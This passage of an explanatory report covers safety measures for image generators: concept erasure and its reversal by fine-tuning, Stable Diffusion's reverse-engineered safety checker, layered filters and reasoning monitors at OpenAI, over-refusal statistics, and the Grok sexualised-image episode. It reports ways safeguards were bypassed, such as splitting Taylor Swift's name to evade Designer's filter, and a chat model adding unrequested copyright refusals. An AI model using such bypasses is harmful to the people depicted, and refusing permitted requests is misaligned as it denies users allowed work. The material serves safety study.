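| SuMa | 12% | 9% | 5% | 17% | 17.2–22.3 |

DUO worked well against nudity but did little to protect characters such as Grumpy Cat. DUO trains the model on pairs of images, one with the unwanted content and one edited to remove it. A nude figure looks very different from a dressed one, but Grumpy Cat differs from an ordinary cat only in details, so those pairs give the model much less to learn from.

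SuMa, the researchers' own method, redirects a whole group of text vectors for the concept to close but harmless neighbours, for example from Grumpy Cat to a generic cat. It has the reverse weakness, working less well on nudity, and it is slow. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest combining it with DUO. Each category contained at most three concepts, and the researchers had to rebuild DUO and STEREO, so small differences in the table mean little. But the gap between 92% and 17% for characters is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

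### Concepts that return after ordinary training

People who download an edited model often train it further for their own purposes. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues found in *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) that this can accidentally undo the removal. They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods, then trained each edited model on randomly chosen images of the same general kind. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they trained the model on pictures of other celebrities. The table shows how often four of the edited models produced the unwanted content before and after the extra training.

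| Method | 100 celebrities | Iron Man | Cars, ships and birds | Offensive images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 0% → 10.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69.3% | 0% → 36.7% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 10.0% → 26.7% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

After MACE had erased ten celebrities from a model, only 20 training steps on 250 images brought some of them back. Erased concepts could also appear in response to prompts that didn't ask for them. For example, one model with cars erased drew a car when given the prompt "a photo of an airplane".

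UCE looks by far the most durable method, but its scores overstate its durability. The edit had left most offensive images in place, which is largely why they did not return. UCE's near-zero score for celebrities may partly reflect damage to faces in general, as in Seo and colleagues' test of UCE. Suriyakumar and colleagues say, however, that they concentrated on settings in which the models stayed useful. They suggest that UCE lasts because its formula redirects the concept's name directly.

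They also proved that, in a simplified, linear diffusion model, some of the erased concept must return if the new training overlaps with what the edit removed. Suppose the erased face corresponds to the direction (1, 0) in the model's weights and a new training face corresponds to (0.6, 0.8). Every step towards the new face also moves the weights 0.6 of that distance towards the old one. Only a new face at a right angle to the erased one, (0, 1), would avoid this, and two human faces are unlikely to have so little in common. Real generators aren't linear, so the proof offers an explanation of the experiments but doesn't predict how a particular model will behave.

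Suriyakumar and colleagues ask who is responsible when a concept comes back this way, the developer who published the model as safe or the user who unknowingly reversed the edit.

### Sturdier erasure and its costs

One response is adversarial training, which repeatedly searches for inputs that still produce the concept and trains the model against them. AdvUnlearn and STEREO both do this, and the SuMa comparison suggests that the variety of inputs matters. AdvUnlearn reduced the recovery of characters to 3% in a test that resembled its training, but recovery was 95% in the harder test. When Nguyen and colleagues had STEREO erase two different vectors for each concept, the recovery rate was still 85%, but it fell to 3% with three vectors. A concept seems to occupy a region of the text encoder's space, and the training has to cover enough of that region.

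Researchers disagree about how much STEREO damages other pictures. Nguyen and colleagues found that using it to erase Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 raised FID from 17.0 to 28.0, while Xiang and colleagues found a rise from only 14.0 to 15.8. Nguyen and colleagues used their own version of STEREO, which may have made the method look worse than it is.

Farashah and colleagues retrain only the text encoder. They pair each of 50 explicit prompts with five harmless versions, such as "a woman in summer dress in garden". They train a small classifier to tell the explicit prompts' vectors from the harmless ones, and train the encoder to make the two indistinguishable. A second objective keeps the harmless vectors close to their original values. Training takes about five seconds. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average success rate of three sets of hostile prompts fell from 92.6% to 1.1%,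 roughly the same as with AdvUnlearn (1.4%). The pictures matched everyday captions better than AdvUnlearn's did, with a CLIP score of 30.7 against 29.2; the unedited model scored 31.5. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, the success rate fell from 42.8% to 7.5%.

This approach blocks access to the concept without trying to delete it, since the denoising network is unchanged. That may be adequate for a hosted product, but users of an open-weight model could restore the original encoder. Farashah and colleagues also leave open whether the effect would survive further training.

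Xiang and colleagues aim at the denoising network's visual knowledge. They take a picture that shows the concept and edit it into a counterpart that doesn't, for example by adding clothes or replacing a famous face with an invented one. They then train the network so that, starting from a noisy version of the first picture, it arrives at the second. The noise it has to predict is

target = (z_t − α · z_ref) / σ

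where z_t is the noisy latent, z_ref is the latent of the counterpart, and α and σ are the shares of picture and noise in the mixture. For a single number, let the original picture have the value 1.0, the counterpart 0.4 and the noise 0.5, with α = 0.8 and σ = 0.6. The noisy value is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. Ordinary training would ask for the true noise, 0.5. The new target is (1.1 − 0.32) / 0.6 = 1.3, and removing that much noise leaves (1.1 − 0.78) / 0.8 = 0.4, the counterpart's value.

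The network is trained to do this both with the prompt and with an empty one. In a recovery test that used no text, Van Gogh's style still returned in 66% of cases after training with the prompt alone. Training with the empty prompt as well reduced this to zero but raised FID to 22.0. Adding an objective that kept the network's predictions for the counterparts unchanged lowered FID to 14.7, close to the unedited model's 14.0.

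In the same text-free test, Taylor Swift's face returned in 94% of cases after STEREO and 6% after VisualErase. Training VisualErase to remove Van Gogh took 14 minutes, about half as long as STEREO, not counting the time spent preparing 1,000 image pairs. The nudity edit sometimes produced a censor-like blur where clothes should have been. The evidence covers only one artist, one celebrity and nudity, all on a model from 2022, and the research group that developed VisualErase also devised the text-free test. None of the seven recovery tests involved further training on new images, which made many earlier edits fail.

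### Checking the picture instead of changing the model

A filter on the finished image avoids the question of what the network still knows. Espresso, the filter that Das and colleagues built, compares each picture with two texts, one for the unacceptable concept and one for an acceptable alternative, such as "R2D2" and "robot". If u and a are the picture's CLIP similarities to the two texts, the filter's confidence that the picture is unacceptable is

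exp(u / 0.01) / (exp(u / 0.01) + exp(a / 0.01))

The division by 0.01 magnifies small differences. With similarities of 0.27 to "R2D2" and 0.25 to "robot", the confidence is 88%.

Das and colleagues compared Espresso, a filter, with seven methods that change the model's weights. They scored the final pictures from 0 to 1 on how strongly they matched the unwanted concept. On I2P prompts, which rarely name the unwanted content, the seven methods scored between 0.57 and 0.87 for nudity, and Espresso scored 0.15. For violence, the seven scored between 0.55 and 0.92, and Espresso scored 0.20. The advantage nearly disappeared for celebrities named in the prompt, where UCE, one of the seven, scored between 0.02 and 0.10 and Espresso between 0 and 0.03. A filter doesn't depend on the wording of the prompt, so it helps most where erasure is weakest. The comparison somewhat favours Espresso, because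 both the filter and the score rely on CLIP.

Espresso's failures come largely from vague descriptions of the forbidden concept. It performed poorly on ordinary captions when the concept was "Nemo", which is also the name of a fictional ship's captain. Changing the description to "Nemo fish" raised its usefulness score on harmless images from 0.37 to 0.97. Some concepts can't be clarified so easily. Espresso missed 14% of nude images and 20% of violent ones, but 42% of hateful images and 53% of disturbing ones, categories on which people often disagree.

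## Filters around commercial generators and the developers' own tests

Companies that run generators on their own servers usually combine several checks, because a filter that works well on nudity can still miss hateful or disturbing images. OpenAI has published test results for several such systems, including some that show how much each check contributes. Stable Diffusion's first filter was much simpler.

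### Stable Diffusion's safety checker

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came with a single check on the finished picture. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) used the public code to work out how it operated. The software turned the picture into a CLIP vector and measured its cosine similarity to 17 stored vectors, one for each unwanted concept. If any similarity exceeded the threshold set for that concept, the user saw a black image.

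Three more vectors represented "special care" concepts. When a picture resembled one of these, the software lowered the thresholds for the other 17. For example, a picture that scored 0.19 against a concept with a threshold of 0.20 would pass, but it would be blocked if it also resembled a special care concept and the threshold dropped to 0.18.

The developers published the vectors but not the words behind them. According to Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, they hid the words to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by encoding long lists of likely candidates with CLIP and comparing the resulting vectors with the published ones. They matched 15 of the 17 exactly and the other two almost exactly. All 17 concerned sex or nudity, and the special care concepts all described children. The filter therefore did not screen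 for violence or gore, even in pictures of children.

The developers gave Rando and colleagues a different reason, saying they hid the list to limit users' exposure to explicit content. The researchers considered this a fair concern but thought hiding the list did more harm than good, because a company building a product on the model could not tell that it needed to add a filter for violence.

The filter also raised false alarms. It blocked 8 of 15 pictures generated from a harmless prompt about Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when Rando and colleagues replaced his name with Joe Biden's, Penélope Cruz's or "a woman". CLIP apparently places pictures of Trump close to one of the forbidden concepts. Schramowski and colleagues found the false-alarm rate too high for their work on steering, though they considered the filter suitable for warning users.

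Another weakness was using one vector for the whole picture. A small explicit area in a detailed scene hardly changes the vector, so the picture can pass. Rando and colleagues suggested checking parts of a picture separately, and OpenAI did something similar a year later.

### The layers around DALL·E 3

DALL·E 3 launched in ChatGPT in October 2023 with five safeguards around the generator. ChatGPT could refuse a request, a classifier checked the conversation for policy violations, and blocklists searched for forbidden terms. ChatGPT also rewrote the prompt, and further classifiers checked the finished picture.

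ChatGPT already expanded short requests into detailed prompts, so OpenAI used the same step to remove public figures' names and describe branded objects generically. In a request for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach, it replaced his name with "a political leader". In another, it replaced LeBron James's name with "a professional basketball player".

Even with the name removed from the prompt, the early version sometimes drew a real celebrity when asked for, say, "a famous pop-star", much as other generators drew Mario when asked for a video game plumber. In a trial with more than 100,000 requests, about 3,500 images, or just under 2.6%, contained public figures. OpenAI responded by refusing more requests, lengthening its blocklist and adding a classifier that looked for public figures in the output. Rewriting could also change the meaning of harmless requests or add people to scenes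 when the user had not asked for any.

OpenAI tested the improved system on two sets of 500 prompts. GPT-4 wrote the first set to request public figures. The early version had produced public figures in 2.5% of the images for these prompts, and the launch version produced none. For the second set, OpenAI chose prompts from trial users that it had found likely to produce a public figure. About 0.7% of these prompts still produced one. ChatGPT refused 33.8%, the image generation system refused 29.0%, and the rest produced images without a public figure. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the refused prompts were acceptable.

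The classifier for racy pictures used CLIP's image encoder, as Stable Diffusion's filter did, but added a small network trained to produce a safety score. OpenAI first labeled a training picture as racy if a text filter had marked its prompt as unsafe. Many of these labels were wrong, because an unsafe prompt can lead to a harmless picture. OpenAI corrected them with a Microsoft image-analysis service, after checking 1,024 pictures by hand to decide which of the service's scores should count as racy.

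To train the classifier to detect small offensive areas, OpenAI pasted racy pictures into harmless ones, covering a fifth of the area. It also pasted harmless pictures into the same places so that the classifier wouldn't learn to detect pasting instead of nudity. In use, the software scored three crops of each picture and kept the highest score. On 64 difficult pictures, many with only a small offensive area, the first version caught one and the final version caught 50. On another test set, the false-alarm rate fell from 22.3% to 10.4%.

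Even a false-positive rate of 10.4% would be high for ordinary use. If 10 of every 1,000 pictures were racy and the classifier performed as it did on the test set, where it caught 88% of the racy pictures, it would block about 9 racy pictures and 103 harmless ones. The harmless pictures in the test were probably harder to judge than most, so the ratio in ordinary use should be better, but OpenAI doesn't publish it.

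### Refusals and over-refusals with GPT-4o

OpenAI measured over-refusal, or blocking something that its own policy allows, for the image generator in GPT-4o. It compared two versions of the safeguards. The first blocked prompts and finished images that its classifiers or monitor flagged. The second also let the chat model refuse a request before calling the image generator.

| Source of the test prompts | Safe outcomes, without → with chat refusals | Correct non-refusals, without → with chat refusals |
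|---|---|---|
| Outside testers trying to break the safeguards | 95.5% → 97.1% | 94.1% → 85.6% |
| Automatically generated conversations | 96.9% → 97.5% | 89.9% → 83.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 92.9% → 93.2% | 99.6% → 99.3% |

On the outside testers' prompts, refusals by the chat model cut unsafe outcomes from 4.5% to 2.9% and raised over-refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the two rates are shares of the same conversations. If they are, the refusals prevented 16 unsafe outcomes per 1,000 conversations and added 85 over-refusals, or about five for each unsafe outcome prevented. That tradeoff would be easy to defend if it prevented sexual images of children, and much harder if it prevented battle scenes in a comic.

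Results changed most for violent, abusive or hateful imagery. On the testers' prompts, safe outcomes rose from 91.4% to 95.2%, while correct non-refusals fell from 91.7% to 79.5%. OpenAI's policy for these subjects depends heavily on context. It generally allows violence in fiction and permits hateful symbols in critical or educational settings, so a model that reacts to the subject alone will refuse many acceptable requests. OpenAI also acknowledges that some bullying is recognisable only to its target.

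On the real-world prompts, chat refusals made almost no difference. Over-refusals stayed below 1%, but nearly 7% of outcomes were unsafe, a higher rate than for prompts written to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI doesn't explain why the rate was higher. It drew the prompts from several safety categories, so the figure isn't the unsafe rate for all requests to ChatGPT.

OpenAI deliberately accepted some over-refusal to enforce its launch rule against editing realistic photographs of children. It built a classifier for uploads and set it to treat doubtful cases as children. In a test, the classifier recognised 97% of about 1,100 realistic pictures of children. A fifth of the pictures it labelled as realistic children were mislabelled, and many of these probably showed young-looking adults.

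### Reasoning monitors in ChatGPT Images 2.0

When OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, its main safeguard was a safety reasoning model that the company uses as a monitor. A version of this model had checked GPT-4o's finished images. In Images 2.0, it also examined the prompt and any uploaded pictures, after text classifiers had made a first check.

OpenAI tested the system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. A separate AI grader judged each generated image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus as the verdict. OpenAI then worked out which of the forbidden images each layer would have stopped.

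| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

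In standard mode, the image layer missed 12.7% of the 685 images and the prompt layer missed 22.8%. The prompt layer caught 60 of the images that the image layer missed, and both layers missed the other 27. That is not much more than the 20 or so (2.9%) that both would have missed if their misses had been unrelated. Adding the second layer therefore helped almost as much as it could have, given its own error rate.

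The filters had lower recall in thinking mode, but unsafe images reached users at nearly the same rate as in standard mode. That rate is the rate at which the model produces unsafe images multiplied by the share the filters miss, which is 22.0% × 3.9%, or about 0.9%, in standard mode and 6.7% × 12.5%, or about 0.8%, in thinking mode. OpenAI had trained thinking mode to turn a forbidden request into a harmless picture, so the filters had fewer unsafe images to catch. The first 3,112 prompts produced so few unsafe images that OpenAI ran the prompts again to get enough to measure recall.

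The same training may have caused the lower recall. If the model avoids the most obvious violations, those that remain are probably harder to recognise. The sharp drop in the prompt layer's recall fits this explanation, though OpenAI doesn't test it.

OpenAI reports that 99.1% of outputs in standard mode were safe, but the model produced an acceptable image 78% of the time before any filter acted. The 96.1% recall is therefore a better measure of the filters. That figure also depends on the grader, because any forbidden image the grader accepted would count as safe. The grader and the monitor both apply OpenAI's policies, and if they overlook the same things, the true recall is lower.

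### Images 2.5 and the trouble with comparing system cards

When OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September 2026, it ran the two new models, Sunburst and Flare, and the older Images 2.0 on the same adversarial prompts.

| Model | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |

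The drop from 1.64% to 1.09% may be due to chance. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which compares two systems using only the prompts on which their outcomes differ. None of the differences in unsafe images was statistically significant, either overall or in any category.

Some categories had too few prompts to show a real improvement. For extremism, the unsafe share fell from 2.56% to zero, which fits a drop from one unsafe image to none in a group of 39 prompts. For sexual content, the published percentages fit a drop from four unsafe images to one in a group of 193 prompts.

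Rates from different system cards are not comparable. OpenAI reported an unsafe rate for Images 2.0 of 0.87% in April and 1.64% in September, for what it describes as the same product. It doesn't explain the difference, which could come from harder prompts, a different mix of categories or a stricter grader. Comparing the April rate for Images 2.0 with the September rate for Sunburst would suggest that safety had become worse, although Sunburst did at least as well as Images 2.0 on the same prompts. GPT-4o's 2.9% came from another set of prompts, so it can't be used to measure progress since 2025.

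The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 also give no results for copyrighted characters, logos or artworks, and they don't report over-refusal. The September card counts every blocked prompt as "unsafe generation blocked", even if the generator would have answered it with a harmless picture. OpenAI blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts with Sunburst, but readers can't tell from the card how many of those blocks were necessary.

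OpenAI gives no separate result for real people's likenesses. It puts fabricated or compromising pictures of real people in an "other" category with religious figures, religious satire and jailbreak attempts. Sunburst's unsafe rate in that category was 1.64%.

These rates don't apply to ordinary requests, because OpenAI chose the prompts to cause violations. But at 4 billion images a week, even one unsafe image in a million would mean 4,000 unsafe images a week.

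Outside groups have reported much higher failure rates for election images. Before the 2024 United States election, the Center for Countering Digital Hate ran 40 prompts on each of ChatGPT Plus, Midjourney, Image Creator and DreamStudio. Neowin's *AI tools like ChatGPT Plus and Midjourney are generating fake election images* reports that 41% of the 160 tests produced election disinformation. In October 2026, Ahmed and Doyle repeated tests from the spring on six generators for the Brennan Center. Their report, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (2026), found real safety improvements at only one company.

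The gap is widest for OpenAI, which reports an unsafe rate of 0.35% for political prompts with Sunburst. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), published in October, reports that OpenAI's new generator produced images spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. The two figures don't necessarily contradict each other, because OpenAI counts only violations of its own policy, and its political prompts may have included few requests of the kind NewsGuard made. But a low rate in a system card doesn't mean outsiders will find the generator hard to misuse.

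### Rules about real people

OpenAI's policy on public figures, which its filters enforce, has changed direction more than once. DALL·E at first refused only prominent politicians. According to *New DALL-E content sharing policy*, a notice on OpenAI's forum, the company then extended the refusal to all public figures and to uploads containing realistic faces. In exchange, it allowed users to share photorealistic generated faces on social media. DALL·E 3 kept the ban on public figures.

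In March 2025, OpenAI dropped its ban on depicting adult public figures with GPT-4o's image generator. It applied the same safeguards to public figures as to uploaded photographs of anyone else, and continued to block realistic pictures of underage public figures. Joanne Jang, then the head of model behaviour at OpenAI, defended the change in a personal essay, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025). She wrote that the company didn't want to decide who was important enough for special protection, so it created an opt-out list open to anyone its models could depict.

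Jang argued more broadly that developers tend to overlook the satire, education and harmless jokes that blanket refusals prevent, because harmful pictures attract attention and nobody sees the pictures that were never made. Jang thought it a mistake to require small everyday benefits to outweigh a hypothetical worst case. Some earlier refusals, such as declining to make a person in a picture heavier or give them more Asian-looking eyes, had also insultingly implied that these features were offensive. Jang wrote that for minors, OpenAI chose the stricter option whenever there was doubt.

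The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* points to competition from xAI's Grok, which placed almost no restrictions on images, and political pressure on American companies to moderate less as other possible motives for the looser rules. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) warned that a more capable and less restricted tool would worsen fears about deepfakes. It noted that politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know that they could. In *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, the developer Simon Willison wondered instead whether public figures would rush to join the opt-out list.

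As with opt-outs from training data, the person affected has to act, which is easier for an actor with an agent than for a local councillor. For most private people, the greater risk is that someone else uploads their photograph. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) prohibits editing a picture of any real person without explicit consent, but a filter can't detect whether the user has obtained it. The risk has grown as editing has improved. In early tests, Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) found Images 2.5 much better than its predecessor at keeping people recognisable.

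OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. They ban nonconsensual intimate content outright, as well as other pictures that use a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". A caricature of a minister should therefore be acceptable, but not a realistic fake photograph of the minister taking a bribe.

OpenAI chose the opposite default for its Sora video app. Its *Creating with Sora safely* describes blocking public figures unless they had agreed to appear through a feature that let people control their own likeness. The rule did not at first cover people who had died. In October 2025, OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful videos. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025), the company acknowledged strong free speech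 interests in depicting historical figures but said that public figures and their families should ultimately have control. Michigan Public (2025) reports that OpenAI also announced new Sora policies after Hollywood studios, unions and talent agencies raised concerns.

Meta had less success with an opt-out for private people. In July 2026, it introduced Muse Image, which let users put any adult with a public Instagram account into a generated picture by tagging the account. Meta did not notify people when someone used their likeness, and they had to change a setting to prevent such use. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) quotes objections from the campaign group Public Citizen and the talent agency CAA, which wanted documented consent first. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members to opt out. Meta replied that its safeguards would prevent violent, sexual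 or defamatory pictures of real people.

A researcher told Lawfare that developers don't yet have a reliable technical way to prevent nudified pictures. The Heritage Foundation's *Meta Abandons Its AI-Generating Tool, but Public-Safety Guardrails Are Needed* recounts that Meta soon withdrew the feature. OpenAI's opt-out for public figures had met less resistance, perhaps because public figures expect others to depict them and because the opt-out didn't connect the generator to strangers' photo albums.

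### Artists and studios

OpenAI has been more cautious about artists than about public figures. DALL·E 3 refused requests for images in the style of a living artist, and OpenAI supported this rule with a blocklist of names. GPT-4o's image generator kept the rule, which goes further than copyright law requires. OpenAI said it was responding to concerns in the creative community.

The limits of the rule became obvious within days of GPT-4o's release, when users turned family photographs, pets and internet memes into pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company that Hayao Miyazaki co-founded. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used one as his profile picture. *Inside the history of ChatGPT’s viral Studio Ghibli-style images* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) quotes the company's explanation that it refuses requests for the styles of individual living artists but "permits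 broader studio styles".

The distinction between a living artist's style and a studio's style is easy to apply to the words in a prompt but makes little difference to the pictures, because Studio Ghibli's look is largely that of Hayao Miyazaki, who was alive at the time. The handling of prompts was also inconsistent. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles* found that ChatGPT produced some Ghibli-style pictures and refused others with a copyright warning. The article suggests that the warnings came from the chat model's own behaviour and not from a deliberate restriction.

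There may be a legal reason for treating individual artists differently. A commentator in GZERO Media's *What we learned from a week of AI-generated cartoons* considers fair use an open question, but suggests that courts could be less sympathetic to a model optimised and marketed to imitate a particular author, because its output could replace that author's work in the market. The same reasoning could apply to a studio, whose films also compete for customers.

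Josh Weigensberg, a lawyer O'Brien and Parvini interviewed, pointed out that what people call style sometimes includes specific elements of a film, and that a generated picture might reproduce these closely enough to raise a copyright issue. He also asked whether OpenAI had permission to train on the films, a question OpenAI didn't answer. The artist Karla Ortiz, who was suing other image generator companies, accused OpenAI of using Ghibli's name and reputation to promote its products. She would object to this even if no picture infringed copyright.

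The episode also involved a real person's likeness when, on 28 March 2025, the White House posted a Ghibli-style picture of a woman crying, a citizen of the Dominican Republic. A rule about artists' names does not address the use of her likeness, and a filter for realistic deepfakes may miss the picture because it is a cartoon.

### Watermarks and provenance data

Developers also mark generated pictures so that people can trace them. OpenAI attaches metadata in the C2PA format, an industry standard for recording where a file came from. Since Images 2.5, it has also used SynthID, a system from Google DeepMind that embeds an invisible watermark in the picture itself. The watermark is meant to help when the metadata is missing.

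The Next Web notes that platforms, screenshots and re-encoding routinely remove metadata, and that invisible watermarks vary in how well they survive. People also need a tool that looks for a watermark. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests in which most popular chatbots failed to identify AI-generated images, including some they had made themselves.

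A detected watermark is good evidence that a picture came from a particular company's generator, but a missing one proves very little, since the picture may come from a model that doesn't add watermarks or may have lost its watermark in copying. Provenance data can help a newspaper reject a fake photograph or help a platform find its source. It doesn't stop anyone from making the picture, and proof that a nude is fake does little to help the person it depicts when her classmates are passing it around.

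## Sexual images of real people made with public tools

In January 2024, sexually explicit AI-generated pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X (formerly Twitter). One post drew more than 45 million views before X suspended the account behind it. X then blocked searches for her name for a few days. 404 Media traced the pictures to a Telegram group whose members recommended Microsoft Designer, a free tool that used DALL·E 3. Designer refused prompts containing Swift's name, but users could get around the block by inserting a word between her first and last names, and they described sexual scenes without using sexual terms. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its filters for explicit content, but it tightened its prompt filter as a precaution.

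The people who made those pictures had to look for gaps in a filter, but two years later users of the chatbot Grok could get similar ones just by asking.

### Grok on X

Grok comes from xAI (now part of SpaceX and called SpaceX Super Intelligence), which also owned X at the time. Anyone on X could reply to another person's photograph and ask Grok's account to change it, and the account would post the edited picture publicly. The Independent dates the editing feature to 29 December 2025. On 31 December, Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports that the account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. The feature launched too close to Musk's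 posts for anyone to separate their effects.

Many users asked Grok to undress women or show them in bikinis and sexual poses, and they did not need to disguise their requests. The research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 requests and 20,000 images between 25 December and 1 January. Its *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that 95% of the messages mentioning Grok were replies to other people's posts and that 83% of the people making requests appeared to be men. About 6% of the images showed public figures, more than 350 in all.

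On 8 or 9 January 2026 (reports differ), X restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying users. On 14 January, it said nobody could use the account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. According to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026), this pledge covered only places where undressing real people in pictures is illegal. Conger and colleagues report that the account then mostly stopped putting women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

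Neither limit applied to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual pictures in private. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that most contained nudity or sexual activity, some of it involving political figures or people who appeared to be minors. The group's brief doesn't explain how it selected the conversations, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common such content was on the app. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images, linked the app to sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

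The problem lasted for months. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that Wired had found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised pictures even when users said the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

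In its public statements, the company put most of the responsibility on users. On 3 January, Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. X later declared "zero tolerance" for nonconsensual nudity.

### Counting the images

Two organisations estimated how many sexualised images Grok's account had posted on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 11 days beginning on 29 December. It classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Grok had posted about 4.62 million images in that period, so each image in the sample stood for about 231:

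12,995 × 231.07 ≈ 3.0 million

The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that probably showed children, which scales up to about 23,300.

With a random sample this large, chance adds little uncertainty to the main estimate. If p is the share of sexualised images and n is the size of the sample, the standard error of the share is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0034

The 95% range extends about two standard errors, or 0.66 percentage points, either way. That is about 31,000 images, which gives a range of 2.97 to 3.03 million. The estimate for children is much less precise, with a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, because it depends on only 101 images.

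Mistakes by the classifier could matter about ten times as much as chance. The Center used an AI tool with an F1 score of 95%, where

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The same score can result from different kinds of error. If the tool missed nothing, its recall would be 100% and its precision about 90.5%, so the true total would be 2.7 million. If it raised no false alarms, those percentages would be reversed and the true total would be 3.3 million. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) mentions that the Center also reviewed images by hand, which may have removed some of these errors.

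The New York Times reached a lower figure of at least 1.8 million. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether each image was sexual. They also checked a selection by hand. The table compares both estimates with the AI Forensics sample.

| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Conger and colleagues | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
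| Period | 11 days from 29 December | 31 December to 8 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women, men or children | Sexualised images of women | People in minimal attire |
| Share of images | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 3.0 million of 4.6 million | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | – |

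Different definitions explain much of the gap between 65% and 41%. AI Forensics found that 81% of the pictures of people in minimal attire showed women. If the same was true of the Center's sexualised images, about 53% of all the images Grok posted were sexualised pictures of women, which would account for about half of the gap. The rest probably comes from Conger and colleagues' deliberately conservative method. Another researcher put the sexualised share at 85%, according to TechSpot.

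The Center's definition is also broad. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* quotes the definition, which covers photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions or situations, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. A holiday picture of someone in a swimsuit would count, as would Musk's picture of himself in a bikini.

Neither estimate measures how many images were nonconsensual. The Center didn't examine the prompts, so its 3 million includes edits of strangers' photographs, pictures that people requested of themselves, and images of invented people generated from text alone. The high proportion of replies in the AI Forensics data suggests that users often targeted other people, but it doesn't establish how often. The detection company Copyleaks tried to count nonconsensual images directly and found roughly one a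 minute on 31 December in the stream it observed, while the Center's estimate works out at 190 sexualised images a minute. Copyleaks called its figure conservative and looked at only one day near the start of the surge, so the rate of nonconsensual images could lie almost anywhere between the two.

Some accounts do not make this distinction. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, describes all 3 million images as nonconsensual. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) describes the 23,000 images of children as child sexual abuse material. The Center had counted sexualised images that probably showed children, and an image of a child in swimwear may not meet a country's legal definition of such material.

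The estimates also leave out some harm. They cover only pictures that Grok's account posted publicly on X, not the ones people made privately in the app. AI Forensics points out that a picture can humiliate someone without being sexual, such as an edit that removes a Muslim woman's hijab.

### The effect of X's decisions

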